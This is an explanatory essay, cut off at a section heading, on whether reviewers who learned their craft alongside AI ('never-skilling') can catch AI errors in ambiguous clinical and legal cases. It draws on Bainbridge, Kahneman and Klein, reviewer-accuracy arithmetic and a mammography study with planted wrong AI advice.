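# Can people who never built their own judgment oversee AI in ambiguous cases?

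## The reviewer's job and the meaning of never-skilling

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before treating the patient, and a lawyer reads a drafted opinion before it goes to the client. Hospitals, law firms, employers and lawmakers rely on this check as a safeguard, but it works only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Until a few years ago, nearly all reviewers had learned the work without AI. Many students and trainees now learn it with AI, and a literature, most of it medical, addresses the worry that some of them will end up supervising work they never learned to do themselves.

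A reviewer is a person who must accept, change, reject or refer an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes the first three options as the ordinary pattern for clinicians handling AI recommendations in hospitals. Referring means passing the case to someone more senior or more specialised. This is sensible when reviewers can tell that a case is beyond them, but juniors do not always do it. In a survey by Britain's General Medical Council (GMC, 2025), 21% of trainee doctors said they had hesitated to escalate a patient's care at least once in the past year. The question was not about AI, but a trainee who is reluctant to trouble a senior about a patient may be just as reluctant to do so about an AI recommendation that looks fine.

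One reason to keep a human reviewer is that AI systems make mistakes, but that reason weakens as they improve, and Greengrass cites experiments in which a large language model outperformed physicians on several diagnostic and management tasks. A stronger reason is that the reviewer may have information the system lacks about the physical examination, the patient's circumstances and wishes, or what the local hospital can offer. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision, and in some fields the law requires a human check.

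The reviewer often sees a case only after the AI has proposed an answer. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen describes a primary care programme at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham in which an AI agent takes the patient's history, drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, and sends the physician a structured summary, all before the physician starts thinking about the case.

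### Two ambiguous cases

A case is ambiguous when the written rules or protocols do not settle it, so competent people must weigh conflicting considerations. When a protocol does settle a case, a reviewer can compare the AI's output with the protocol.

Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes an ischaemic stroke. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) prevent such clots but increase bleeding. For most patients, the rule for prescribing them is simple. According to *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026), the benefit exceeds the harm once stroke risk reaches 1–2% a year, which a patient typically reaches with a single risk factor such as high blood pressure.

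Now suppose the patient has recently survived a bleed inside the brain. Most trials of anticoagulants excluded such people, according to the meta-analysis *Efficacy and Safety of Drug and Device Strategies for Stroke Prevention*, so the simple rule may not cover this patient. The PRESTIGE-AF trial did enrol them, and randomly assigned 319 survivors to a modern anticoagulant or to none. *Not All Brain Bleeds Are Equal* (Abdul Rehman, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.83 ischaemic strokes per 100 patient-years with the drug and 8.60 without it, and 5.00 new brain bleeds with the drug and 0.82 without it. The drug therefore cut ischaemic strokes by about 90% but increased brain bleeds about sixfold. The combined rate was lower with the drug, but an ischaemic stroke and a brain bleed do not do equivalent damage, and an average cannot identify the patients for whom the risk of bleeding outweighs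 the benefit.

Abdul Rehman and colleagues describe two patients with similar scores on the standard stroke-risk scale. One is 68 and bled deep in the brain while their blood pressure was out of control. The other is 80 and bled near the brain's surface, in one of the lobes. This patient's MRI shows more tiny bleeds, all in the lobes, and widespread iron staining on the brain's surface from old bleeding. Those signs point to cerebral amyloid angiopathy, a chronic disease of the brain's blood vessels that makes another bleed much more likely. According to *Neuroimaging Markers Associated With Recurrent Stroke in Intracerebral Hemorrhage and Atrial Fibrillation*, the researchers running another trial, ENRICH-AF, stopped enrolling patients with lobar bleeds because too many bled again.

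An AI system might advise restarting anticoagulants for the 80-year-old because the stroke score is high, the bleed has stabilised, and anticoagulants greatly reduce the risk of ischaemic stroke. All three reasons are true. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to notice that the advice omits where the bleed was and what the MRI showed, and know that these matter more here than the score.

A more tempting wrong answer would offer a compromise, a device that seals off the pouch of the heart where clots tend to form, and present it as free of bleeding risk. Patients generally need a short course of clot-preventing drugs after the procedure. In CLOSURE-AF, a trial with 912 patients at high risk of both stroke and bleeding, 16.83% of those who got the device had a stroke, a major bleed or another of the outcomes counted, against 13.27% of those on medical treatment. Few of these facts would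 be in the patient's file. (That trial did not concentrate on people who had bled in the brain, so it does not settle their case either.)

The 68-year-old could receive the opposite bad advice, which rules out anticoagulants entirely because of a "previous brain bleed". Restarting them is easier to defend for this patient, though Abdul Rehman and colleagues note that no randomised trial has confirmed it.

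The legal example is invented. A supplier's machine breaks down, a factory stands idle for a month, and the contract excludes liability for "consequential loss". The factory's owner asks whether that phrase rules out a claim for lost profit. Some courts in the jurisdiction have read the phrase narrowly, which could allow a claim for profits lost as a direct result of the breakdown. Others have read it to cover all lost profit, and no higher court has chosen between the two readings. An AI system drafts a confident two-page memo concluding that the clause bars the claim. The memo cites three real decisions and quotes them correctly.

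A reviewer who checks each citation will find nothing wrong, because the problem is the decisions the memo omits. The reviewer would have to suspect that courts have disagreed about a phrase like this, search for the other line of cases, and work out which cases bind the court that would hear the claim. It would also help to notice that the contracts in the three cited decisions mentioned lost profit by name, while this one does not. The client needs to know that the outcome is uncertain, since that affects whether to settle.

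Neither example has an answer key. An output in an ambiguous case is wrong when it omits something that competent people would weigh, or presents an open question as settled. This makes such cases hard to study. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) describes one existing method, the Script Concordance Test, which scores reasoning under uncertainty by comparing a person's answers with those of expert physicians. Experimenters more often choose cases with a known answer, so their results apply to ambiguous cases only by inference.

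### Three ways for skill to go missing

Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI did the work that would have built it. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong practice from an AI system's errors.

Greengrass ties all three to what medical educators call an illness script, a doctor's mental picture of how a disease usually presents and what distinguishes it from similar diseases. The script may never form, may fade, or may form with a mistake in it. Greengrass also suggests that the risk of never-skilling may be greatest in ambiguous cases, because people get the most help with them. This is a hypothesis, but a worrying one, because in those cases reviewers also have the least besides their own judgment to rely on.

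The vocabulary is recent. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) defined all three terms in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. They cited earlier work, so the terms are probably somewhat older. Two months later, Berzin and Topol (2025) used the same three terms to frame a short article in *The Lancet* on preserving clinical skills. Ke and colleagues (2026) then focused on never-skilling. According to Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, they divide it into a failure to acquire clinical reasoning, a failure to learn when AI output needs checking, and a weakening of the habit of monitoring one's own thinking. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) use another term, "upskilling inhibition", to mean fewer opportunities to acquire a skill.

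These are reviews and proposals. The terms spread before there was much data on them, and most of the existing data concerned deskilling. Berzin and Topol cite an observational study in which experienced colonoscopists seemed to become somewhat worse at finding polyps without AI after a period of using it routinely. Every doctor in that study had built the skill before the AI arrived, so the finding cannot show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the start. A skill that fades in experts may also form poorly in beginners, but the practice needed to maintain a skill may differ in amount and kind from the practice needed to build it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* argues that never-skilling and mis-skilling are more fundamental concerns than deskilling for younger clinicians.

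The inference also fails in the other direction. Cottingham mentions a report in which radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. An improvement among trainees in one specialty does not rule out a decline among experienced doctors in another.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher tests the same people without AI before and after a period of using it. To show never-skilling, the researcher compares beginners who learned with AI to similar beginners who learned without it, testing both groups without AI. To show mis-skilling, the researcher must trace a particular AI error into a person's later independent work. For example, a student who follows a misleading AI explanation while it is on the screen has made a mistake, which becomes mis-skilling if the student repeats it a month later without AI.

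### What a missed error can and cannot reveal

Skilled people also follow bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and Greengrass separates two forms. In the first, a person overlooks a problem because no alert appeared, as when the AI summary omits the iron staining and the doctor does not look for it. In the second, a person abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice, as when the doctor is leaning against the blood thinner but switches after reading the AI's recommendation. Either can happen to a consultant with thirty years' experience, so a missed error does not by itself prove never-skilling.

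Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure in each of a hundred cases will be right in about eighty. Reviewers need good calibration to know when to refer a case, and beginners tend to lack it even without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95–98% overestimated their performance.

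Unaided skill is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. Greengrass calls this "AI-off" performance and insists on measuring it separately, because good assisted work does not reliably show what the person has learned. For example, a trainee and a specialist using the same system might hand in identical reports.

That matters more as AI becomes an ordinary part of training. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools, for research and writing as well as clinical decisions, and 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* reports that 39.4% of 2,850 first- and second-year resident doctors surveyed in Japan used generative AI as a search engine. That survey dates from January 2025 and may well understate current use. In law, 57% of the approximately 1,870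 students in Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026) used AI for academic work several times a week or more. In the same survey, 55% expected AI to harm the development of independent judgment among people early in their careers, and 24% expected a benefit. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so this result seems to run against its commercial interest.

None of these figures measures skill. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez collected similar surveys of medical students from several countries and warn against treating heavy use as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning.

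### The question in testable form

Two rates measure how well someone reviews AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong answer. The catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect one. If an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a reviewer who catches and corrects six of the ten errors but spoils nine of the 90 correct answers leaves 87 right, three fewer than the system would have gotten right alone.

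Any comparison between reviewers has to hold the quality of the AI fixed. If a system errs in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, four get through. If a later system errs in 2 cases out of 100 and a much weaker reviewer catches 20% of the errors, fewer than two get through. Patients and clients would be safer in the second case, even though the reviewer would be worse at the job.

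The worry about never-skilled reviewers depends on whether reviewers with low unaided skill miss more errors when AI quality is equal, and whether learning with AI produces such reviewers. To test the first, an experimenter would measure people's unaided skill, then give them all the same AI outputs containing seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in a reviewer's work to measure or train the ability to catch them. To test the second, the experimenter would randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and later test everyone without it. The design would have to distinguish between kinds of help, because answer-giving assistance, which supplies the solution, may have quite different effects from hint-giving assistance, which prompts the learner to find it.

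## Why catching an error may require the skill to do the work

Engineers faced this problem long before AI systems wrote diagnoses or legal memos. By the early 1980s they had automated much of the routine control of industrial plants and aircraft, but they kept people to watch the machines and step in when something went wrong. That raised the question of how those people would keep the skills they needed to step in, and how their successors would learn them.

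### Supervising work one no longer does

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves a plant operator to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because by then something is probably wrong with the plant. But an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice, and both physical skills and rarely used knowledge fade.

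Bainbridge asked whether an unskilled person could monitor an automatic system, and saw two difficulties. First, the monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, a temperature that is right at ten o'clock may be wrong at noon. Second, the engineers installed the system because it made better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring those decisions an impossible task, because the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable and has nothing better to compare them with.

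Bainbridge also thought that operators develop a working knowledge of the plant only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works. People taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand or remember much of it. In 1983, four decades before the term "never-skilling" existed, Bainbridge reported the worry it describes. Former manual operators were still supervising the automated plants, and there was some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

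Written procedures cannot make up for missing skill, because they cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on those operators to supply the intelligence missing from the instructions. Reviewers of ambiguous cases are in much the same position.

The analogy is limited because a plant operator may have minutes or seconds to act, while a lawyer reviewing a memo may have all afternoon. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. *Ironies of Automation* is also a short paper that draws on scattered studies, many of them about manual control. A later reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three domains and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. This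 suggests that the problem persists, but it does not establish that reading a diagnosis is like watching a control panel.

### Practice, feedback and unwritten knowledge

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust expert judgment. Kahneman had long studied how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition was remarkably good, such as commanders of fire crews. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. They held that it is reliable only if the environment offers valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

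A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's hunch about a share price fails the first, no matter how many years the trader has worked.

Learning with AI doesn't affect the first condition, since a patient's symptoms carry the same information as before, but it threatens the second. A trainee who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming one has no guess of their own to test. The trainee learns from the lab results whether the AI was right, which is useful, but not whether they would have reached the right diagnosis alone.

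Trainees could instead make a guess and compare it with the AI's answer. This gives fast feedback, but the feedback is wrong whenever the AI is. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

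Ambiguous cases are hard to learn from even without AI. In the PRESTIGE-AF trial of people who had survived a brain bleed, there were fewer than ten ischaemic strokes and new brain bleeds per 100 patient-years, with or without the blood thinner. So a doctor who makes the wrong choice for one such patient will usually see nothing bad happen that year, and a stroke or bleed will sometimes follow the right choice. No one could learn the best policy from their own few patients. In the contract example, if the parties settle, the lawyer may never find out which reading a court would have chosen.

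An expert's advantage in these cases may therefore come from knowing the trials and from parts of the job that give good feedback, such as reading brain scans. It probably does not come from a trained gut feeling about the whole decision. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by whether experienced people in them performed well. Physicians appeared on both the good and bad lists, and court judges appeared only on the bad one.

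Never-skilling is less of a worry where long experience builds no real skill, because a reviewer without that experience has missed little. Kahneman and Klein give the example of long-term political forecasting, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Where experience does build skill, much of that skill may be tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers identified the cues they were using by questioning them about particular incidents. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nursing and medical publications had not yet described some of the cues, so a trainee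 working only from the textbooks of the day would have missed them.

But researchers then confirmed the cues at a second hospital and built a training programme around them for new nurses. Some tacit knowledge can therefore be made explicit if someone questions the skilled people who have it. A profession whose members all learned with AI might have fewer such people.

Researchers disagree about how much expertise would stay tacit. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) defend Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model, in which novices follow explicit rules and experts respond to familiar situations without deliberating. On this view, an expert's explanation can only approximate the intuition behind it. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that the model underestimates how much experts analyse problems and search through possible solutions. If Gobet is right, less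 experienced reviewers have somewhat better prospects, because explicit analysis is easier to teach than intuition.

Rousse and Scapini think people can become skilled at directing and judging machine work that they could not have produced themselves, and that this takes reflective judgment more than effortless intuition. But they worry that AI may remove the entry-level jobs where people have usually developed that judgment.

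Some of the knowledge needed in the blood-thinner case is already written down. Anyone can read that a bleed near the brain's surface, with certain signs on the MRI, makes another bleed more likely. It is harder to write a rule for a patient whose signs conflict, such as one who bled deep in the brain but has a single tiny old bleed in a lobe. The knowledge needed to judge such a patient is also hard to test, which is one reason Natali and colleagues give for the shortage of systematic evidence on how AI affects medical skill.

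### Three routes to never-skilling

Ke and colleagues propose three ways in which never-skilling could happen.

In the first, the skill never forms because AI supplies the answers. A student seeing a patient with chest pain would normally have to think of the possible causes and work out which findings would separate them. If an AI system lists the causes and the distinguishing findings, the student can produce a good note without doing either. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail but who struggled to explain the reasoning when asked. (This is an anecdote, and it may mean only that the resident had not thought about that patient yet.)

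The second route is poor calibration, in which learners do not find out when to trust an AI output and when to check it. To learn where a system tends to fail, a person has to notice some of its failures, which requires some independent grasp of the right answer. A person without that grasp will see the system as reliable in the cases they cannot judge.

Beginners' overconfidence makes this worse. Tsim and colleagues describe a study in which 80 teams of students treated simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy ranged from 23% to 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussion within the team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it. Kahneman and Klein write that non-experts "do not know when they don't know", and that a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

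The third route is a weakening of self-monitoring, the habit of checking whether one's own reasoning holds up. Greengrass distinguishes between handing over a piece of the work, such as recalling a list of causes, and handing over the judgment of whether the work is good enough. A doctor who asks an AI system for possible diagnoses and then examines them has handed over only the recall, while one who takes a fluent answer as a sign that the case is closed has handed over the judgment as well. This route bears most directly on referral, since people refer a case only if something prompts them to doubt it.

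These are hypotheses. Tsim and colleagues write that Ke and colleagues based them on evidence from outside clinical training, and that direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees "remains absent". Tsim and colleagues also question whether the three routes are separate, since poor calibration and weak self-monitoring may both result from letting AI do the work.

Not every missing skill is a loss. Ke and colleagues themselves point out that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. That is a fair reason not to preserve old skills out of nostalgia, but surgical tools don't recommend operations, while an AI system may give recommendations that a reviewer has to check. A skill that is no longer needed to do the work may still be needed to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

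Ke and colleagues also draw on a finding from education research called the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps beginners, who have no mental framework for a problem, can become redundant or even disruptive once they have one. On its face, this is a reason to give beginners guidance, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to keep AI away from them. Whether guidance helps depends on how much it leaves the learner to do. Students may build the framework by following a worked example step by step, but may not if they just copy a finished answer, which is why it matters so much whether the assistance provides hints or answers. Nan Liu, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cottingham that students should first show they can reason independently, then practise finding an AI system's errors, and only later work alongside it.

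Greengrass adds that even senior doctors can be beginners. A consultant with decades of experience may have no mental picture of a particular rare presentation, and may never form one if an AI system resolves the case before the consultant has thought about it. The speed of learning with practice could distinguish never-skilling from deskilling, because people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. A doctor who once had the skill should therefore improve faster than one who never had it, even if the two do equally badly on a single test without AI.

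### Judging work one cannot do

The opposing argument starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for one word to go with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone who hears it can see that it works. Similarly, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters missed, but those grandmasters could recognise that an idea was sound once someone led them through it.

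These examples differ from review in three ways, so they don't establish that a reviewer could be considerably less skilled than the system and still do the job well. First, the chess players were weaker than Fischer and Kasparov but still among the best in the world. Second, the puzzle can be checked completely, because once a word fits all three clues there is nothing left to examine. Third, the answer was right in both examples, whereas an AI memo's reasoning may be just as easy to follow when its conclusion is wrong.

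People also do not always perform easy checks. Kahneman and Klein discuss another puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake. Still, about half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, even though they had the skill to catch the error.

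By contrast, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn to judge a field they do not practise. They call this ability interactional expertise. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, until they can follow a technical discussion and contribute to it sensibly. If they are right, good review does not strictly require practical skill, but reviewers without it must spend years among people who have it. A junior who discusses cases mainly with an AI system might pick up the same vocabulary, but it is an open question whether they would also develop the same judgment.

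People often seem able to judge work they couldn't do themselves. An editor can tell that a novel sags in the middle without being able to write one, and a judge can decide a dispute over a failed operation without being able to operate. But the judge usually has help, because each side can call expert witnesses and has a strong motive to point out what the other has left out. Editors of scientific journals, similarly, send papers to specialists. Judges and journal editors are often good at using other people's skill, which is valuable, but a reviewer alone with one AI memo has no opposing expert to listen to.

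The history of calculators in schools also gives some reason for calm. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes the fear that calculators would ruin students' mathematics. Schools kept the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The editorial also raises the concern that the comparison is imperfect, because AI systems increasingly do the judging and interpreting that calculators left to students.

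### What kind of error is it?

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what the AI system got wrong. The blood-thinner advice and the contract memo could each contain several kinds of error, and each kind requires different things of a reviewer.

| What is wrong | Examples | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement about a source | A misquoted court decision; a wrong bleeding rate from a trial | The source, and the patience to read it |
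| A missing consideration | The MRI findings; the other line of court decisions | A reason to suspect that something is missing, and then a search |
| Bad weighing | Letting a high stroke score outweigh signs of vessel disease; advising a client to refuse a settlement because one reading seems a little likelier | A sense of how much each consideration should count |

A careful reviewer with little experience can catch the first kind of error. The opposing argument is correct about these errors, and some of them are serious, such as invented court decisions.

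Omissions are harder to catch, but a good general habit may be enough. A junior lawyer who always searches for decisions against the memo's conclusion could find the second line of cases without special knowledge of consequential loss. A junior doctor could look up the inputs to the stroke-risk score and see that the location of the bleed is not one of them. Checklists can teach both habits, but, as Bainbridge points out about procedures, they work less well for omissions that nobody anticipated.

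Asking the system to explain itself is less dependable. Greengrass distinguishes a transparent rule or score, which a clinician can examine directly, from an explanation that a system generates for an otherwise opaque decision. Such an explanation may not accurately describe how the system reached its answer, so the reviewer must check it too. If it omits the MRI, it will not help a reviewer who has not thought of the MRI.

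Errors of weighing leave the inexperienced reviewer with the least to go on. Suppose the AI output mentions the stroke score, the lobar bleed and the iron staining, and then recommends the blood thinner anyway. Every statement in it may be true and nothing important may be missing. The reviewer has to see that the recommendation gives too little weight to the risk of another bleed, and no single document will confirm this. (As noted above, experts may not be very good at this either. Two competent specialists could disagree about a less clear patient.)

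The case that reviewers need the skill to do the work is therefore strong for errors in weighing, moderate for omissions and weak for false statements about sources. An experiment that plants only false statements about sources could overstate how well inexperienced reviewers catch errors in general.

### When review improves the result

Whether review helps overall depends on four quantities, and the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the AI system's accuracy, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. Then:

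final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)cr

The first term is the share of cases in which the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone or at least did not spoil it. The second is the share in which the AI was wrong and the reviewer put it right. Without review, accuracy would be p. Review therefore helps only if it repairs more than it spoils, which means that (1 − p)cr must be greater than pf. Rearranged, the condition is:

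cr / f > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of correct AI outputs for every wrong one, which is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and about 32 when it is 97% accurate. The standard a reviewer has to meet therefore rises steeply as AI improves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert catches 70% of errors, corrects 90% of those caught and introduces errors into 3% of correct outputs. A novice catches 30% of errors, corrects half of those and introduces errors into 5% of correct outputs. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

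| Reviewer | AI alone gets right | Reviewer spoils | Reviewer repairs | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 900 | 27 | 63 | 936 |
| Novice | 900 | 45 | 15 | 870 |
| Same expert, better AI | 970 | 29 | 19 | 960 |

With the 90% system, the expert raises accuracy to 93.6%, and the novice lowers it to 87.0%. The novice's ratio of cr to f is 3, so the novice would improve only systems that are less than 75% accurate. The expert's ratio is 21, so the expert would improve systems up to about 95% accurate. With a 97% system, the expert would lower accuracy to 96.0%.

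The novice does much better by referring doubtful cases. Suppose the novice sends a senior colleague every case they would otherwise have changed, and the senior is right in 95% of them. The novice refers 75 cases in 1,000, and final accuracy rises to about 0.926. The AI was already right in 45 of those 75 cases, so the senior only has to be right in more than 60% of them to improve on the AI alone.

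But novices refer only the cases they doubt. They miss 70 of the AI's 100 errors, so even an infallible senior would raise accuracy only to 0.930, slightly below what the expert achieves alone. Referral also requires a skilled senior. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor who is out of practice cannot take over either. Today's novices would be the seniors in twenty years.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others. With the 97% system, the expert corrects 19 errors and introduces 29. The review would still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were, on average, a little more than one and a half times as harmful as the introduced ones. A hospital might reasonably keep a reviewer who prevents a few deaths but orders some unnecessary tests. The expert could also become more reluctant to overrule the AI. If they still caught as many errors but changed fewer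 than 2% of its correct outputs to wrong ones, they would improve on its accuracy.

The formula fits ambiguous cases less well, because p is defined for cases that have a right answer. The distinction between catching an error and correcting it is still useful, though. In the contract case, a reviewer who finds the second line of decisions has nearly finished, because the right response is to tell the client the question is open. In the blood-thinner case, a reviewer who notices the missing MRI findings still has to decide what to do about them. Two reviewers with the same catch rate could therefore differ a good deal in how much they help.

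How well real reviewers score on these rates is a matter for experiments that give people deliberately wrong AI advice.

### When errors become rare

The example of the 97% system assumed that the expert would keep catching 70% of errors, which is probably optimistic. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from around 1950 suggesting that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people could not do the basic job of watching for unlikely failures, and that operators would stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

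Reading AI outputs is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure should not be applied to it. But two other mechanisms could have a similar effect. The first is that a smaller share of the expert's interventions is justified as the system becomes more accurate. With the 90% system, the expert rejects 70 wrong outputs in 1,000 and spoils 27 correct ones, so most interventions are justified. With the 97% system, the expert rejects only 21 wrong outputs and spoils 29 correct ones. An expert who found this out would sensibly intervene less.

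That would lower the catch rate, but it might not lower accuracy. If the expert's catch rate fell to 40% and the wrongful override rate fell to 1%, final accuracy would be 0.971, just above the AI's accuracy without review.

The second mechanism is that a more accurate system gives juniors fewer errors to learn from. A junior who reviews 20 outputs a day from a 97% accurate system will encounter about three errors a week. If the system is 99.5% accurate, the junior will encounter one every two weeks, and will learn from it only if someone notices it. The practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential becomes scarce just as the remaining errors very likely become harder to see. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

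The obvious fixes have their own problems. Alarms can direct attention to unusual cases, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without paying attention to them, and a reviewer can presumably tick a box in the same way. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Anyone who plants errors in the work a reviewer checks has to deal with that objection.

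### Reviewing a system that is better than the reviewer

Medicine now faces, in practice, the impossible task Bainbridge described, monitoring a machine that is used because it does the job better. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them before settling on one. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and web searches, and in 22% when they could not. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

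These results count against review by generalists, at least if they review by working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's. At 83% accuracy, the AI produces nearly five correct diagnoses for every wrong one. Suppose a doctor spots half of its errors and replaces 36% of those with the right diagnosis. Review would then help only if the doctor replaced fewer than about 4% of the AI's correct diagnoses with wrong ones. A doctor who gets about two-thirds of such cases wrong when working alone would need great restraint in overruling the AI to stay below that limit. The 36% figure may also be too high, since the cases the AI gets wrong may be especially hard for doctors too.

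However, comparing doctors with a system does not measure how well doctors would review its work. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to order the test that confirms or rules it out. The study also used generalists for the comparison, and 박 notes an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. The study was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with actual patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

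Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. Kahneman and Klein still agreed that humans should keep supervising algorithms, partly because someone has to notice when conditions change.

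The Microsoft cases also had known diagnoses, so they were difficult but not ambiguous in the sense used here. The case of the 80-year-old with atrial fibrillation and a lobar bleed is ambiguous because it is unclear how to treat the patient, even though the diagnosis is certain. Tsim and colleagues contrast two experiments that bear on this difference. In one, access to a large language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In the other, it improved their decisions about managing patients, and they spent longer on each case. Tsim and colleagues suggest that physicians had to weigh the AI's output against details of the patient that were unavailable to the model, though the experiments did not test this.

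If that interpretation is right, a reviewer can be worse than the AI at diagnosis and still improve the decision. The reviewer might learn that the 80-year-old falls often, or that the patient watched a spouse live with the effects of a severe stroke and fears a stroke more than another bleed. Almost anyone could write those facts down, but knowing to ask about them and judging how much they should change the decision takes some understanding of how to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.

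## Medical experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

To measure how often people catch AI mistakes, researchers need AI outputs they know are wrong. Some invent an AI system and write its mistakes themselves, while others use a real model and look at the cases it got wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues took the first approach in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to give the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

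When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced readers rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would have seen little difference between its junior and senior radiologists.

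### Students who could not do the task alone

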